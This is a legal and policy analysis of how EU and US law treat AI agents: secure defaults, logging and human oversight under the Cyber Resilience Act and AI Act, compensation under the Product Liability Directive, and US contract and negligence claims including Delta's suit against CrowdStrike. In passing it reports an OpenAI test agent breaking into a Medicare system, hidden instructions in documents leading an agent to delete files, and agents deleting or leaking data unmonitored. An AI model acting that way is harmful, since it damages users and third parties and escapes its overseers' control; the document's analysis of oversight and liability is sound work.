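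The Cyber Resilience Act lets the user opt out of logging, but "user" is not among the 51 terms it defines. If the user is a programmer at a factory, she can turn off logging on her work laptop, and her employer loses the record. If the user is the factory, its IT department could keep control of the setting. Business versions of a coding agent should give administrators that control, because the employer has to investigate when something goes wrong.

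The agent should not be able to reach the switch. The requirement to protect a product's configuration from unauthorised changes arguably already forbids designs that allow this.

### Deadlines, fines and the guidance of July 2026

The Cyber Resilience Act's first major duties began on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the second notice. The manufacturer must send these reports to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also tell affected users. These duties also apply to products already on the market (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour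 Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026*, 2026).

The reporting deadline is counted from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. The European Commission interprets this as the point when an initial assessment reaches a reasonable degree of certainty, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an article on an unofficial website about the law. ENISA's reporting platform doesn't yet record that moment for exploited flaws, so manufacturers have to prove it from their own files. A vendor that keeps records but never reads them could go a long time without becoming aware of a problem. OpenAI, for example, had records of the Medicare breach for almost eight weeks before it found them.

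OpenAI would probably not have had to report that breach under the Act even if the website had been European. The reporting duty concerns the security of a product on the market and of its users' systems. OpenAI was running an internal test, and its agent broke into a system that did not belong to a customer.

The rules on defaults and logging apply from 11 December 2027. Products on the market by then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards. AWS similarly left existing storage buckets as they were when it changed the default for new ones, though agents change more often than buckets.

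According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, a change is substantial if it alters the product's security risk in a way the manufacturer had not already considered. The size of the change does not matter, and an ordinary security fix usually does not count. Replacing an agent's language model might count, since one of Anthropic's internal agents behaved differently after its model was replaced. However, a vendor could state in its first risk assessment that it expects to replace the model regularly, and later argue that it had considered the risk. Regulators should accept that argument only if the vendor had also considered how a more capable model might use the same tools.

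A manufacturer that breaks the main rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small firms do not face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The fines do not compensate people whose data an agent has leaked or deleted, because a different EU law covers compensation.

The Commission published its guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance runs to more than 80 pages and does not change the Act's duties or dates. It is not binding, but Jones Day expects national authorities to use it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* calls the guidance finalised, whereas cyberresilienceact.eu explains that the Commission has approved the content but will not formally adopt it until every language version is ready.

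Vendors are still waiting for technical standards. A manufacturer that follows a recognised European standard will be presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, somewhat like California's safe harbour for passwords. The Commission had not recognised any such standard when it published its guidance. The two core standards were due by the end of October 2026, and some others not until October 2027, less than two months before the main duties begin.

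Without a standard, much depends on the vendor's own judgement of whether its default is secure. The Act requires stricter assessment for listed types of product, such as password managers, firewalls and virtual assistants for smart homes. Coding agents and office agents are not on the list as such, so most of their vendors will be able to assess their own products, though an authority can challenge the result afterwards.

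### Three agent products

The Commission's worked examples of remote data processing include a banking app, a smart thermostat, an e-reader, an industrial robot and a cellular network. None of them is an AI agent, so applying the Cyber Resilience Act to agents takes some interpretation.

A commercial coding agent such as Claude Code is the clearest case. The programmer installs and runs it on her computer, it connects to a network, and a company supplies it as part of its business. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the guidance treats software that runs on the user's device as a product. The rules on defaults and logging should therefore apply in full, subject to the exemption for older products.

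The language model behind the agent runs on a server, which brings in the rule on remote data processing. Such processing counts as part of the product if it passes three tests:

- it takes place at a distance from the user's device
- the product could not perform one of its functions without it
- the manufacturer designed and developed the software, or someone did so under its responsibility

Anthropic's servers meet all three conditions for Claude Code, which cannot work without a model. The answer changes if a smaller company sells a coding agent that sends requests to another company's model. The model still runs at a distance and the agent still needs it, but the smaller company did not develop it and is not responsible for its development, so the model service appears to fall outside the product. The seller would still have to assess what the model might do to a customer's computer,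 because that is a risk of the product it sells, but it would have little power to change the model.

The rules on secure defaults and logging do not apply to the clerk's agent builder, Copilot Studio. She opens it in a browser and installs nothing, and the agent runs on Microsoft's servers. Browser access alone does not make software a product under these rules.

Another European law, the NIS2 Directive, covers medium-sized and large cloud providers. It mainly governs how they protect their own networks and systems. This should make Microsoft's data centres harder to break into, but it doesn't determine whether a new agent starts with an approval prompt switched on.

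An installed app could change the result. Many staff use Copilot Studio agents inside Teams, which runs on their computers. If running such an agent counts as one of Teams' functions, the servers behind it might count as remote data processing and come under the Act. Microsoft could reply that Teams works without agents. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, which comes from an industry group, raises the opposite concern, that cloud services will face overlapping duties under both laws, and criticizes the guidance for not settling the matter.

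The distinction between installed software and cloud services makes little sense for agents. Whether the clerk opens the builder in a browser or in an app, the agent has the same access to the mailbox and nobody is watching it at 11.40 pm. Lawmakers made the distinction because they were writing a law about products and already had one about cloud services. But the law about cloud services does not cover the defaults that customers receive, and a cloud vendor can change those for everyone more easily than a vendor of installed software can.

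Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers a free open-source agent such as OpenClaw depends mainly on whether anyone supplies it commercially. The Act excludes free software that its makers do not monetise. Charging for the software makes it commercial, and so can charging more than cost for support, using the software to sell other services, or requiring personal data for purposes unrelated to running it securely. Publishing new versions regularly, receiving money or code from companies, and accepting donations without intending to make a profit do not make a project commercial.

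An unpaid contributor to somebody else's project has no duties. A foundation or company that provides long-term support for a project meant for commercial use may be an "open-source software steward". Only organisations can be stewards, so an individual who runs a project alone is not one. A steward must write a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in development. It does not have to provide secure defaults or a log, and it faces no fines.

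This follows the distinction drawn earlier between OpenClaw's volunteers and the companies that profit from their work. It also leaves a gap, because the Linux Foundation, which now hosts MCP, would probably be a steward and not a manufacturer. If so, the Act would not require it to add a "dangerous mode" switch to the MCP kits, and that duty of care would fall on each company that built a product with them. Separately, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy complains that the Commission did not exempt organisations from the rules for stewards if they give a project only incidental help.

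A hosting company that charges for a ready-made OpenClaw installation might be a manufacturer if it sells the software under its own name or substantially modifies it. But if it runs the agent on its own servers and the piano teacher uses it only through a browser, the company may be selling a service, as the agent builder does. It could then have the fewest duties under the Act even though it does most of the setup.

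| Product | Are a secure default and a log required? | Who has duties | What could change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial coding agent on a computer | Yes, from December 2027 | The vendor, including for its own model servers | A model from another company |
| Agent builder used only in a browser | No | The cloud provider, for its own systems under NIS2 | An installed app that depends on the builder |
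| Free open-source agent | No, if nobody monetises it | Nobody, or a steward with lighter duties | Paid support, resale or another commercial use |

### What the AI Act adds for high-risk systems

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies based on what an AI system is for, not where it runs, so it can cover a cloud-based agent builder. For high-risk systems, it also requires much more than the Cyber Resilience Act does.

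The vendor must build the system to log events automatically throughout its life and design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too readily, disregard its output and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor the system in use. Vendor and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different rule.

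| | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act, for high-risk systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What brings a system in | It is a product that connects to a device or network | Its intended purpose |
| Logging | On at first, but the user can opt out | Built in, with no general opt-out |
| How long to keep logs | No stated period | At least six months |
| Human review | Not required | The deployer must assign somebody able to do it |

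Six months of logs would have covered the false bank details, which came to light weeks later. Of the two laws, only the AI Act comes close to requiring someone to review what the agent does.

These duties have not yet taken effect. In June 2026, the European Parliament and the Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use and 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. The first date is nine days before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act begin.

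### Why most office agents fall outside

A system can be high-risk because it is a product such as a machine or medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its maker intends it for use in one of eight listed areas, which include education, employment and the administration of justice. An agent that answers suppliers about late bearings is outside all eight, but if a colleague in personnel used the same platform to build one that ranked job applicants, it would normally be high-risk.

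Classification is difficult for a vendor whose platform can serve both high-risk and other uses. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose AI system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses. The exclusion must appear in all relevant material, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

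If the final guidelines keep this rule, vendors of office agents could not avoid the high-risk duties by leaving their products' purpose unstated. A vendor that advertised its builder for "any task in your company" might have to meet those duties for the whole platform, and the clerk's agent would then get the same log and stop button. Most vendors would probably exclude the listed uses instead, because that is cheaper and would lose them few customers. The high-risk duties would then still not cover the supplier agent.

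An exclusion can also shift the burden to the customer. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's legal role. The original vendor normally has to help by supplying documents, known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The factory could therefore acquire an AI provider's duties because someone in personnel typed a few sentences into an agent builder, and the vendor, which knows the software best, would not have to help. The vendor could at least make the builder detect such instructions and block publication of the agent.

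There is a case for leaving ordinary office agents out of the AI Act's oversight and logging requirements. The Act aims chiefly to protect people's safety and fundamental rights. A factory whose agent accepts a late delivery loses only money, and it can decide for itself how much to spend on preventing that. A bakery owner should not need a trained overseer and six months of logs for an agent that tells customers her opening hours.

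But an agent can do serious damage in a use that sounds harmless. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*. Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The losses were small because Claude was only running a vending machine, but an AI purchasing agent at a factory does similar work with far more money. Its mistakes can also harm suppliers who never agreed to deal with software.

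They argue more broadly that the AI Act is designed for systems with stable risks and clear roles for the companies involved, whereas an agent's risks depend on the tools and data a customer gives it. They also warn that software companies have sometimes pushed risk onto users who had little practical control over it, which fits the clerk's position well. However, their detailed analysis concentrates on agents that are already high-risk and run on the most capable models, so it is better evidence that the duties suit agents poorly than that lawmakers should extend them to every office.

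A narrower extension would avoid most of the burden. Lawmakers could apply the Cyber Resilience Act's rules on defaults and logging to cloud-based agent builders and require approval only for a short list of dangerous actions. The bakery's agent would never need approval because it takes none of those actions.

The AI Act's oversight duty alone would not have been enough for the factory. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the duty a poor fit for systems that vendors design to work largely without people. Even a trained overseer who read every log entry the next morning would have been too late to stop the reply about the bearings.

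## Compensation under the EU Product Liability Directive

A person whose files an AI agent has deleted may be able to claim compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. Fines under the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act do not compensate her. The revised directive replaces one from 1985, when most products were physical goods.

Suppose that in 2027 an interior-design firm in Zagreb subscribes to a newly launched agent platform. An employee builds an agent that tidies project folders and sends documents to clients. One client has given the firm access to her online storage so that it can use photographs of her kitchen. While running unmonitored, the agent deletes her family videos as supposed duplicates. It also emails a list of other clients' names, addresses and budgets to a tile supplier. A hotel that had hired the firm hears about the leak and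 cancels its contract.

All three losses come from the same agent on the same evening, but the Directive covers only the deleted videos.

### Liability without proof of carelessness

Under ordinary negligence rules, the client would have to show that the platform's vendor had been careless, which is hard for someone who has never seen the platform's code or test results. The Directive imposes strict liability instead. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a claimant must prove that a defect in the product caused her damage, but not that anyone was at fault. A vendor that had tested its platform thoroughly could still have to pay. It would owe nothing if the platform was as safe as people could expect and the employee had told the agent to delete the videos.

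The Directive defines software as a product. In the final text before publication, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the recitals (explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles) include AI systems in this definition and apply it whether customers install the software or use it through the cloud. The purchasing clerk's browser-based agent builder is therefore a product under the Directive, although the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act do not cover it.

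The platform's vendor is also liable for defects in components that it builds in or allows others to build in. If it uses another company's language model and a defect in the model makes the platform defective, the client can sue either company for the full amount. According to the recitals, however, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, so the vendor would probably not be liable if the employee had attached a faulty MCP server from a public directory. It could be liable if it had presented the server as part of its platform.

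### Which products and countries

The Directive applies to products that companies first supply or put into use in the EU after 8 December 2026. In May 2026, the EU corrected the date from 9 December, which many summaries still use.

Each member state also has to pass its own law to implement the Directive. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's count from late summer, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were aiming to finish in the autumn, so more countries have probably finished since. Claimants normally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has turned it into national law, so a client in Madrid might have to wait for rights that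 a client in Zagreb already has.

Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a later substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. The Directive's wording is narrower, since only a substantial modification creates what the recitals treat as a new product. Where no product-safety law sets another threshold, the test resembles the Cyber Resilience Act's, but the change must also alter the product's performance, purpose or type. Replacing an old platform's language model could meet this test.

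### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large can expect, and they look at safety, not usefulness. An agent is not defective merely because it writes clumsy emails, but it may be if it deletes files outside its project folder.

Courts must consider a product's foreseeable use, which the recitals extend to some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A user who has approved dozens of prompts that day and approves the next without reading it makes much the same mistake. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command, so a vendor would struggle to argue that this mistake was unforeseeable. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so advice in the manual to keep backups would be a weak defence.

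Courts also consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product is defective. If a weakness in the platform had allowed instructions hidden in a supplier's document to make the agent delete the videos, the vendor could not reduce its liability by blaming the attacker.

Makers of ordinary goods can escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product left their control. This defence is much narrower for software vendors, because the Directive treats a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. If the Zagreb platform was safe in March and the vendor introduced a worse model in April, the vendor is responsible for defects in the new version. It is also responsible for failing to supply an update needed for safety, but not for an owner's failure to install one. That exception doesn't apply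 to the Zagreb platform, because it runs on the vendor's servers and the design firm has nothing to install.

A vendor can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so the vendor's own ignorance is no excuse. The defence would be weak against claims over hidden instructions or accidental deletion, which are both well known, but it might work for a new kind of failure. Countries can exclude the defence in some circumstances, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to do so.

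Releasing a better version does not by itself make the old one defective. Anthropic's change to Claude Code's default approval setting, for example, would not prove that the previous default was unsafe. Without this rule, a vendor might leave a poor default in place for fear that improving it would be taken as an admission of a defect.

### Missing monitoring as a defect

The Directive does not mention human monitoring of AI agents, and no court has yet had a chance to apply the new rules to the question. The client's best argument would be that running unwatched is a foreseeable use, since vendors sell agents for that purpose. People can reasonably expect a product sold for unattended work not to permanently destroy files without a check.

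The vendor could argue that the design firm chose not to watch its agent. That argument would be strong if the platform had required approval for deletions and the firm had deliberately turned this off, but weak if the platform offered no approval step, no alert and no way to restore deleted files. In the second case, a court would probably still describe the defect as permanent deletion without a safeguard, because the vendor could have fixed it without monitoring, such as by keeping deleted files for 30 days.

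If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, courts deciding whether it is defective must consider whether it failed to do so. The recitals give a smoke alarm as an example. A company that sold separate monitoring software to block harmful deletions could therefore face a claim if the software failed to block this one, though no such software catches everything and one miss would not by itself prove it defective.

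The recitals are clearer about logging. If European or national law requires a product to be able to log its operation and the product cannot, a court should presume that it is defective. This presumption will help only where such a requirement exists, and there is probably none for the design firm's browser-based agent.

Even where the presumption applies, the client has to connect the defect to her loss. Courts presume that connection when the damage is of a kind the defect typically causes. Lost videos are a typical result of poor controls on deletion, but not of a missing log. She would need another argument to show that the missing log caused her loss.

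### When the vendor has no log

The client doesn't have the vendor's records, but she can seek them under the Directive. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The request has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the vendor to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which might mean turning several thousand log entries into a readable account of what the agent did that evening. The vendor can ask for evidence from her too, such as the sharing settings on her storage folder.

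The court presumes that the product was defective if:

- the vendor fails to disclose evidence as required
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use

In technically difficult cases, the court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the client shows that this is likely but still faces excessive difficulty proving it after disclosure. Under the recitals, she does not have to explain how the AI system works. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

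A vendor cannot disclose a log it never created. Under the recitals, courts can require new documents, but only ones that the vendor can compile from evidence it already has. The presumption for failing to disclose evidence therefore probably does not apply, and the client's position depends on why the log is missing.

| What happened to the record | Likely effect on the client's claim |
| --- | --- |
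| The vendor has it but does not comply with the disclosure duty | The court presumes a defect |
| The law required the product to be able to log, and it could not | The court presumes a defect, but she still has to deal with causation |
| The law did not require a log, and none exists | No presumption from the gap alone; she can rely on excessive difficulty if a defect is likely |
| The vendor deleted the log after its normal storage period | Probably the same, unless another rule required the vendor to keep it |
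| Only the design firm has it | National rules decide whether she can get it from the firm, if she sues only the vendor |

In the Zagreb case, the claimant could show that the videos disappeared while the agent was working in the folder and that nobody at the firm remembers asking for their deletion. A judge might well find that a defect was likely. But the vendor could suggest that the employee gave a careless instruction, and without a log neither side could prove what the employee typed.

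The rules therefore give vendors mixed incentives to keep detailed logs. A log can provide the evidence that makes a vendor pay, so a cynical vendor might prefer to keep none. But a log could also show that the agent did exactly what the employee asked, and without one, the vendor would find it harder to rebut a presumption. Lawmakers could remove most of the advantage of keeping no records by requiring agent platforms to log actions such as deletions, since the existing presumption would then apply to platforms that could not log them.

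Short storage periods cause a similar problem. A claimant has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable, and generally no more than ten years after the product reached the market. A vendor that keeps records for only a month, as Microsoft does by default with Entra sign-ins, may have nothing left to disclose if the client first looks for her videos the following Christmas.

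### Who pays for the three losses

| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? | Main claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The client's family videos | Yes, if the platform was defective | Client against the platform vendor, and possibly the model developer |
| The leaked client list | No, not as a leak | People on the list against the firm, and sometimes the vendor, under data-protection law |
| The cancelled hotel contract | No | Firm against the vendor under their contract or national law |

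The videos qualify because the Directive covers the destruction of data that people do not use for professional purposes. The kitchen photographs might not have qualified, because the firm was using them for its work and the recitals exclude data used even partly for professional purposes. If the client can restore the videos from a backup at no cost, she may have no financial loss to claim. Otherwise, she can claim the cost of recovering them. National law determines whether she can also claim for their sentimental value.

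The vendor cannot use its terms of service to exclude her claim. It also cannot pay her less because the design firm failed to watch the agent, since the Directive does not let a third party's mistake reduce the vendor's liability to the injured person. Her own negligence can reduce that liability. A contract dividing responsibility between vendor and deployer may help them split the compensation afterwards, but it does not affect what the vendor owes her.

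She might also sue the firm under her contract with it or for negligence. The firm could be strictly liable too, because the Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. It is unclear whether typing instructions into an agent builder counts as developing a product. If it does, an employee who sets up an agent this way could make their employer a manufacturer.

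The people on the leaked list have to claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It allows claims for financial loss and for non-material harm such as distress, but claimants must show actual damage. The firm is the natural defendant because it decided how to use their data. The vendor, which handled the data on the firm's behalf, is liable only if it broke its own duties under the GDPR or went against the firm's lawful instructions. The Product Liability Directive could still apply if the leak led to a medically recognised psychological injury, which counts as personal injury.

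The firm cannot recover the value of the hotel contract under the Directive, which compensates only damage suffered by natural persons, not companies. A self-employed designer could not recover it either, because the Directive does not cover lost business on its own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also distinguishes harm to people from lost money, and notes that the bank JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the customer. The factory in the earlier examples would recover nothing under the Directive for its delayed bearings or its three misdirected payments.

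The client's claim would also fail if the firm had used a free agent that volunteers supplied outside any commercial activity. The Directive excludes such software, and publishing code in an open repository does not by itself make it commercial. But a company that builds the volunteers' code into a product it sells is liable for defects in that code. A host that sold a ready-made OpenClaw service under its own brand could therefore owe compensation when OpenClaw's contributors would not. The rule puts the cost on the business that earns money from the software and can buy insurance.

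The loss the Directive covers may be the smallest of the three. Recovering a few videos might cost several hundred euros, much less than a hotel contract is worth. Eversheds Sutherland notes that the new rules remove the €500 threshold for property claims, but few people would hire a lawyer and a software expert to recover several hundred euros. The threat of liability will probably influence vendors more when one defect affects thousands of consumers who can sue together.

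### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive to help people who sue under national rules based on fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have created a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harm. It would also have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

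The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, and formally withdrew it that October. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes the Commission's stated reason, "No foreseeable agreement". Commissioner Jozef Síkela later blamed reluctance among national governments (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed US Vice President JD Vance's criticism of European regulation, but that the proposal was already in trouble.

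Parliament was also divided. Axel Voss, the centre-right member leading its work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025). Parliament's internal-market committee considered the law premature and unnecessary. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems* reports that a July 2025 study for Parliament found both the Product Liability Directive and the withdrawn proposal inadequate for high-risk AI. In December, the legal-affairs committee voted overwhelmingly not to challenge the withdrawal (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*).

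Incidents involving AI agents have since revived the argument. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has said the AI Act is enough for the risks of autonomous agents. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, objects that its fines can punish a company without compensating the victim. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members asked for new liability rules. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay.

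The comparison helps her case less than it seems to, because the Product Liability Directive will soon treat software much like a charger. Benifei identifies a real gap, but reviving the old proposal would do little to fill it for ordinary office agents. The proposal's disclosure powers covered only high-risk systems, and the Zagreb agent is not one. It also dealt with non-contractual claims, whereas the design firm's dispute with its vendor would depend mostly on their contract. Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover the testing and development of AI. That would address incidents such as the Medicare breach, which happened during an internal test.

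## Contracts, negligence and liability proposals in the United States

The Zagreb design firm had to rely on its contract to recover the value of its lost hotel job. American businesses usually have to start with the contract too, because American law has no general counterpart to the European rule that software is a product. Suppose the factory in the earlier examples is in Georgia and paid a stranger $50,000 for the three invoices. It wants the platform vendor to cover the loss because the agent could change payment details without anyone's approval.

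### Why software vendors have seldom paid

The vendor would first point to its terms of service. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* explains that developers supply software "as is" and disclaim all liability in long contracts that consumers have little or no power to negotiate. Courts eventually rejected similar disclaimers from makers of physical goods, but software vendors still rely on theirs.

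Business contracts often cap what the vendor owes and exclude knock-on losses such as missed sales. If the factory pays $200 a month and the cap is one year's fees, it can recover at most $2,400 of its $50,000 loss. A cap is somewhat reasonable, since a vendor charging $200 a month cannot guarantee every payment its customers make. A large customer can bargain for a higher cap, but the purchasing clerk could only accept the terms offered.

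The factory could instead claim that the vendor was negligent, but it would face the economic loss rule. Under this rule, a company that has a contract with a vendor generally can't sue it in negligence for purely financial harm. The reasoning is that the two sides could have settled in their contract who would bear such losses, and a negligence claim would let one of them avoid the terms they agreed to. The rule doesn't cover injuries or damage to other property, but money sent to the wrong account is a purely financial loss.

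The economic loss rule may not block claims over deleted data. *Negligence* (2026), a summary of a court ruling, describes a company called Cavalry that temporarily lost all its electronic data in a ransomware attack. The judge found this loss "sufficiently tangible" to count as property damage, so the rule did not block the claim. If other courts agree, a company whose agent wiped its order database could have a negligence claim, unlike the factory. A court might still treat the loss of a few files differently from the loss of everything.

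A negligence claim also requires a standard of care, and Hyperdimensional notes that lawyers have struggled to define one for software developers. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (2025) says that Microsoft, the US standards agency NIST and others have published standards for secure coding, but nobody enforces them. Firms often ignore them to save money and release products sooner.

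Under strict product liability, the factory would not have to prove carelessness. USENIX, an association for computing professionals, explains that modern product liability is meant to keep courts from examining the small facts of every $100 purchase. But it applies only to products, and *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) quotes the definition of a product in the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, as "tangible personal property". An agent builder that runs in a browser does not fit this definition well. The Restatement does not bind courts, and families have brought strict liability claims for harm to people against Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots. But even if a court accepted that the factory's agent builder was a product, strict liability does not usually cover purely financial losses.

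Dark Reading's *Software Security* gives an example of how these obstacles can combine. Attackers exploited file-transfer software from Progress Software in a campaign that affected more than 40 million people. When the article appeared, Progress had so far avoided liability for its customers' losses, although a class action was under way. It planned to claim the full $15 million of its cyber insurance.

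### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon. On 19 July 2024, the company released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, and Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights. Delta sued in a Georgia state court that October. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* puts the claim at $500 million.

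CrowdStrike raised the same defences that the factory would face. NBC Philadelphia reports that the company relied on a clause limiting its liability, a cap on damages and Georgia's economic loss rule. *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (Reuters, 2025) reports that Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe dismissed parts of the case on 16 May 2025 but let Delta try to prove gross negligence. Gross negligence means carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake.

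The table follows CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. The right-hand column is an invented comparison and not part of the case.

| Delta's claim | Position after the ruling | What a similar claim about agents might involve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gross negligence | Goes ahead | A vendor gives every customer a new model without testing whether it deletes files |
| Trespass | Goes ahead | A vendor changes agents on customers' computers after the customers blocked changes |
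| Fraud | Cut back | A vendor advertises an approval step that it knows does not work |
| Strict product liability | Delta had withdrawn it | A customer argues that the agent platform is a defective product |

News outlets disagreed about who had won. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage* reported that most of the suit could go forward, while Transportation Today wrote that the judge had dismissed most of it. The cap on damages may matter more than the number of surviving claims. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit any award to less than $10 million, which would be under 2% of what Delta wants. Courts in many states are reluctant to let a cap protect a grossly negligent vendor, so the gross negligence claim is probably Delta's best chance of a larger award.

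According to FOX 5 Atlanta, Delta's negligence claim rests on an alleged confidential relationship between the two companies. An airline that works closely with its security supplier has a chance of proving such a relationship, but the factory, which bought a standard subscription online, has a much smaller chance.

The judge decided only which of Delta's claims could continue, so Delta has not yet proved any of them. CrowdStrike stated in *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of an annual report filed in March 2026, that both sides were still gathering evidence and that it could not estimate its possible losses.

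Passengers whose flights were delayed had no contract with CrowdStrike, much as the factory's suppliers have none with the agent vendor. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* reports that a federal judge dismissed their suit because the Airline Deregulation Act overrode their claims. The passengers' appeal was pending in March 2026. Because the decision was based on a law about airlines, it offers little guidance on whether outsiders could sue over an agent's mistake.

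Even without losing in court, CrowdStrike recorded about $178 million in expenses for the outage and related matters over two financial years, after deducting expected insurance payments. Costs on that scale give a vendor a reason to test its updates, but they arose because one mistake hit thousands of organisations on the same day. Agents that misdirect $50,000 in one incident and $8,000 in another would put much less pressure on their vendor, even if the total were large.

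### From the 2023 strategy to California's laws

President Biden's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed shifting liability onto companies that fail to take reasonable precautions with their software. In *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability*, Pell and Dempsey (2024) discuss what such a system might look like and mention that the subject is often called the "third rail of cybersecurity policy", meaning that it is politically dangerous to take up.

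A general liability system would need legislation, which an administration cannot enact alone. Two years after the strategy, *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* still listed the lack of vendor liability among the causes of insecure software. Federal agencies meanwhile relied on voluntary measures, including CISA's pledge and the guidance planned in its October 2026 strategy. These measures do not give the factory a claim for its $50,000.

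*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that California's AB 316, approved in October 2025, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously. If the law applied to the supplier agent, neither the vendor nor the factory could avoid responsibility by blaming the agent. The vendor could still argue that the clerk gave poor instructions or that the contract capped its liability. AB 316 does not decide how the vendor and deployer should share the loss.

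A second California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to have safety frameworks, manage risks and report critical incidents. It may apply to the company that trained the clerk's language model but not to a smaller company that built an agent platform on it.

### Dempsey's minimum standard and safe harbour

No vendor can ship flawless software, so a law that punished every flaw would be unworkable. In *Standards for Software Liability*, Jim Dempsey, a policy adviser at Stanford, starts by asking how many flaws are too many. He argues that existing security frameworks are too vague to answer this because they describe how developers should work. He would look first at the product they deliver, as a building inspector looks at the building.

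Vumetric's *On Software Liabilities* (2024) describes three groups of flaws: easy ones that the vendor should have caught, obscure ones that nobody could expect it to find, and those in between. Dempsey would make avoiding the easy ones a legal minimum, drawing on a list of common software weaknesses kept by the non-profit MITRE. For other flaws, a vendor that had followed a sound development process could claim a safe harbour.

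The MITRE list includes passwords written into code and functions that lack a login. The missing login on LangFlow's MCP settings page would be an obvious candidate for the floor. A customer harmed by it would not have to argue about what a reasonable developer does, and the vendor would know beforehand what to fix. *Standards for Software Liability* is partly an attempt to limit litigation costs in this way and to answer the objection that security always depends on context.

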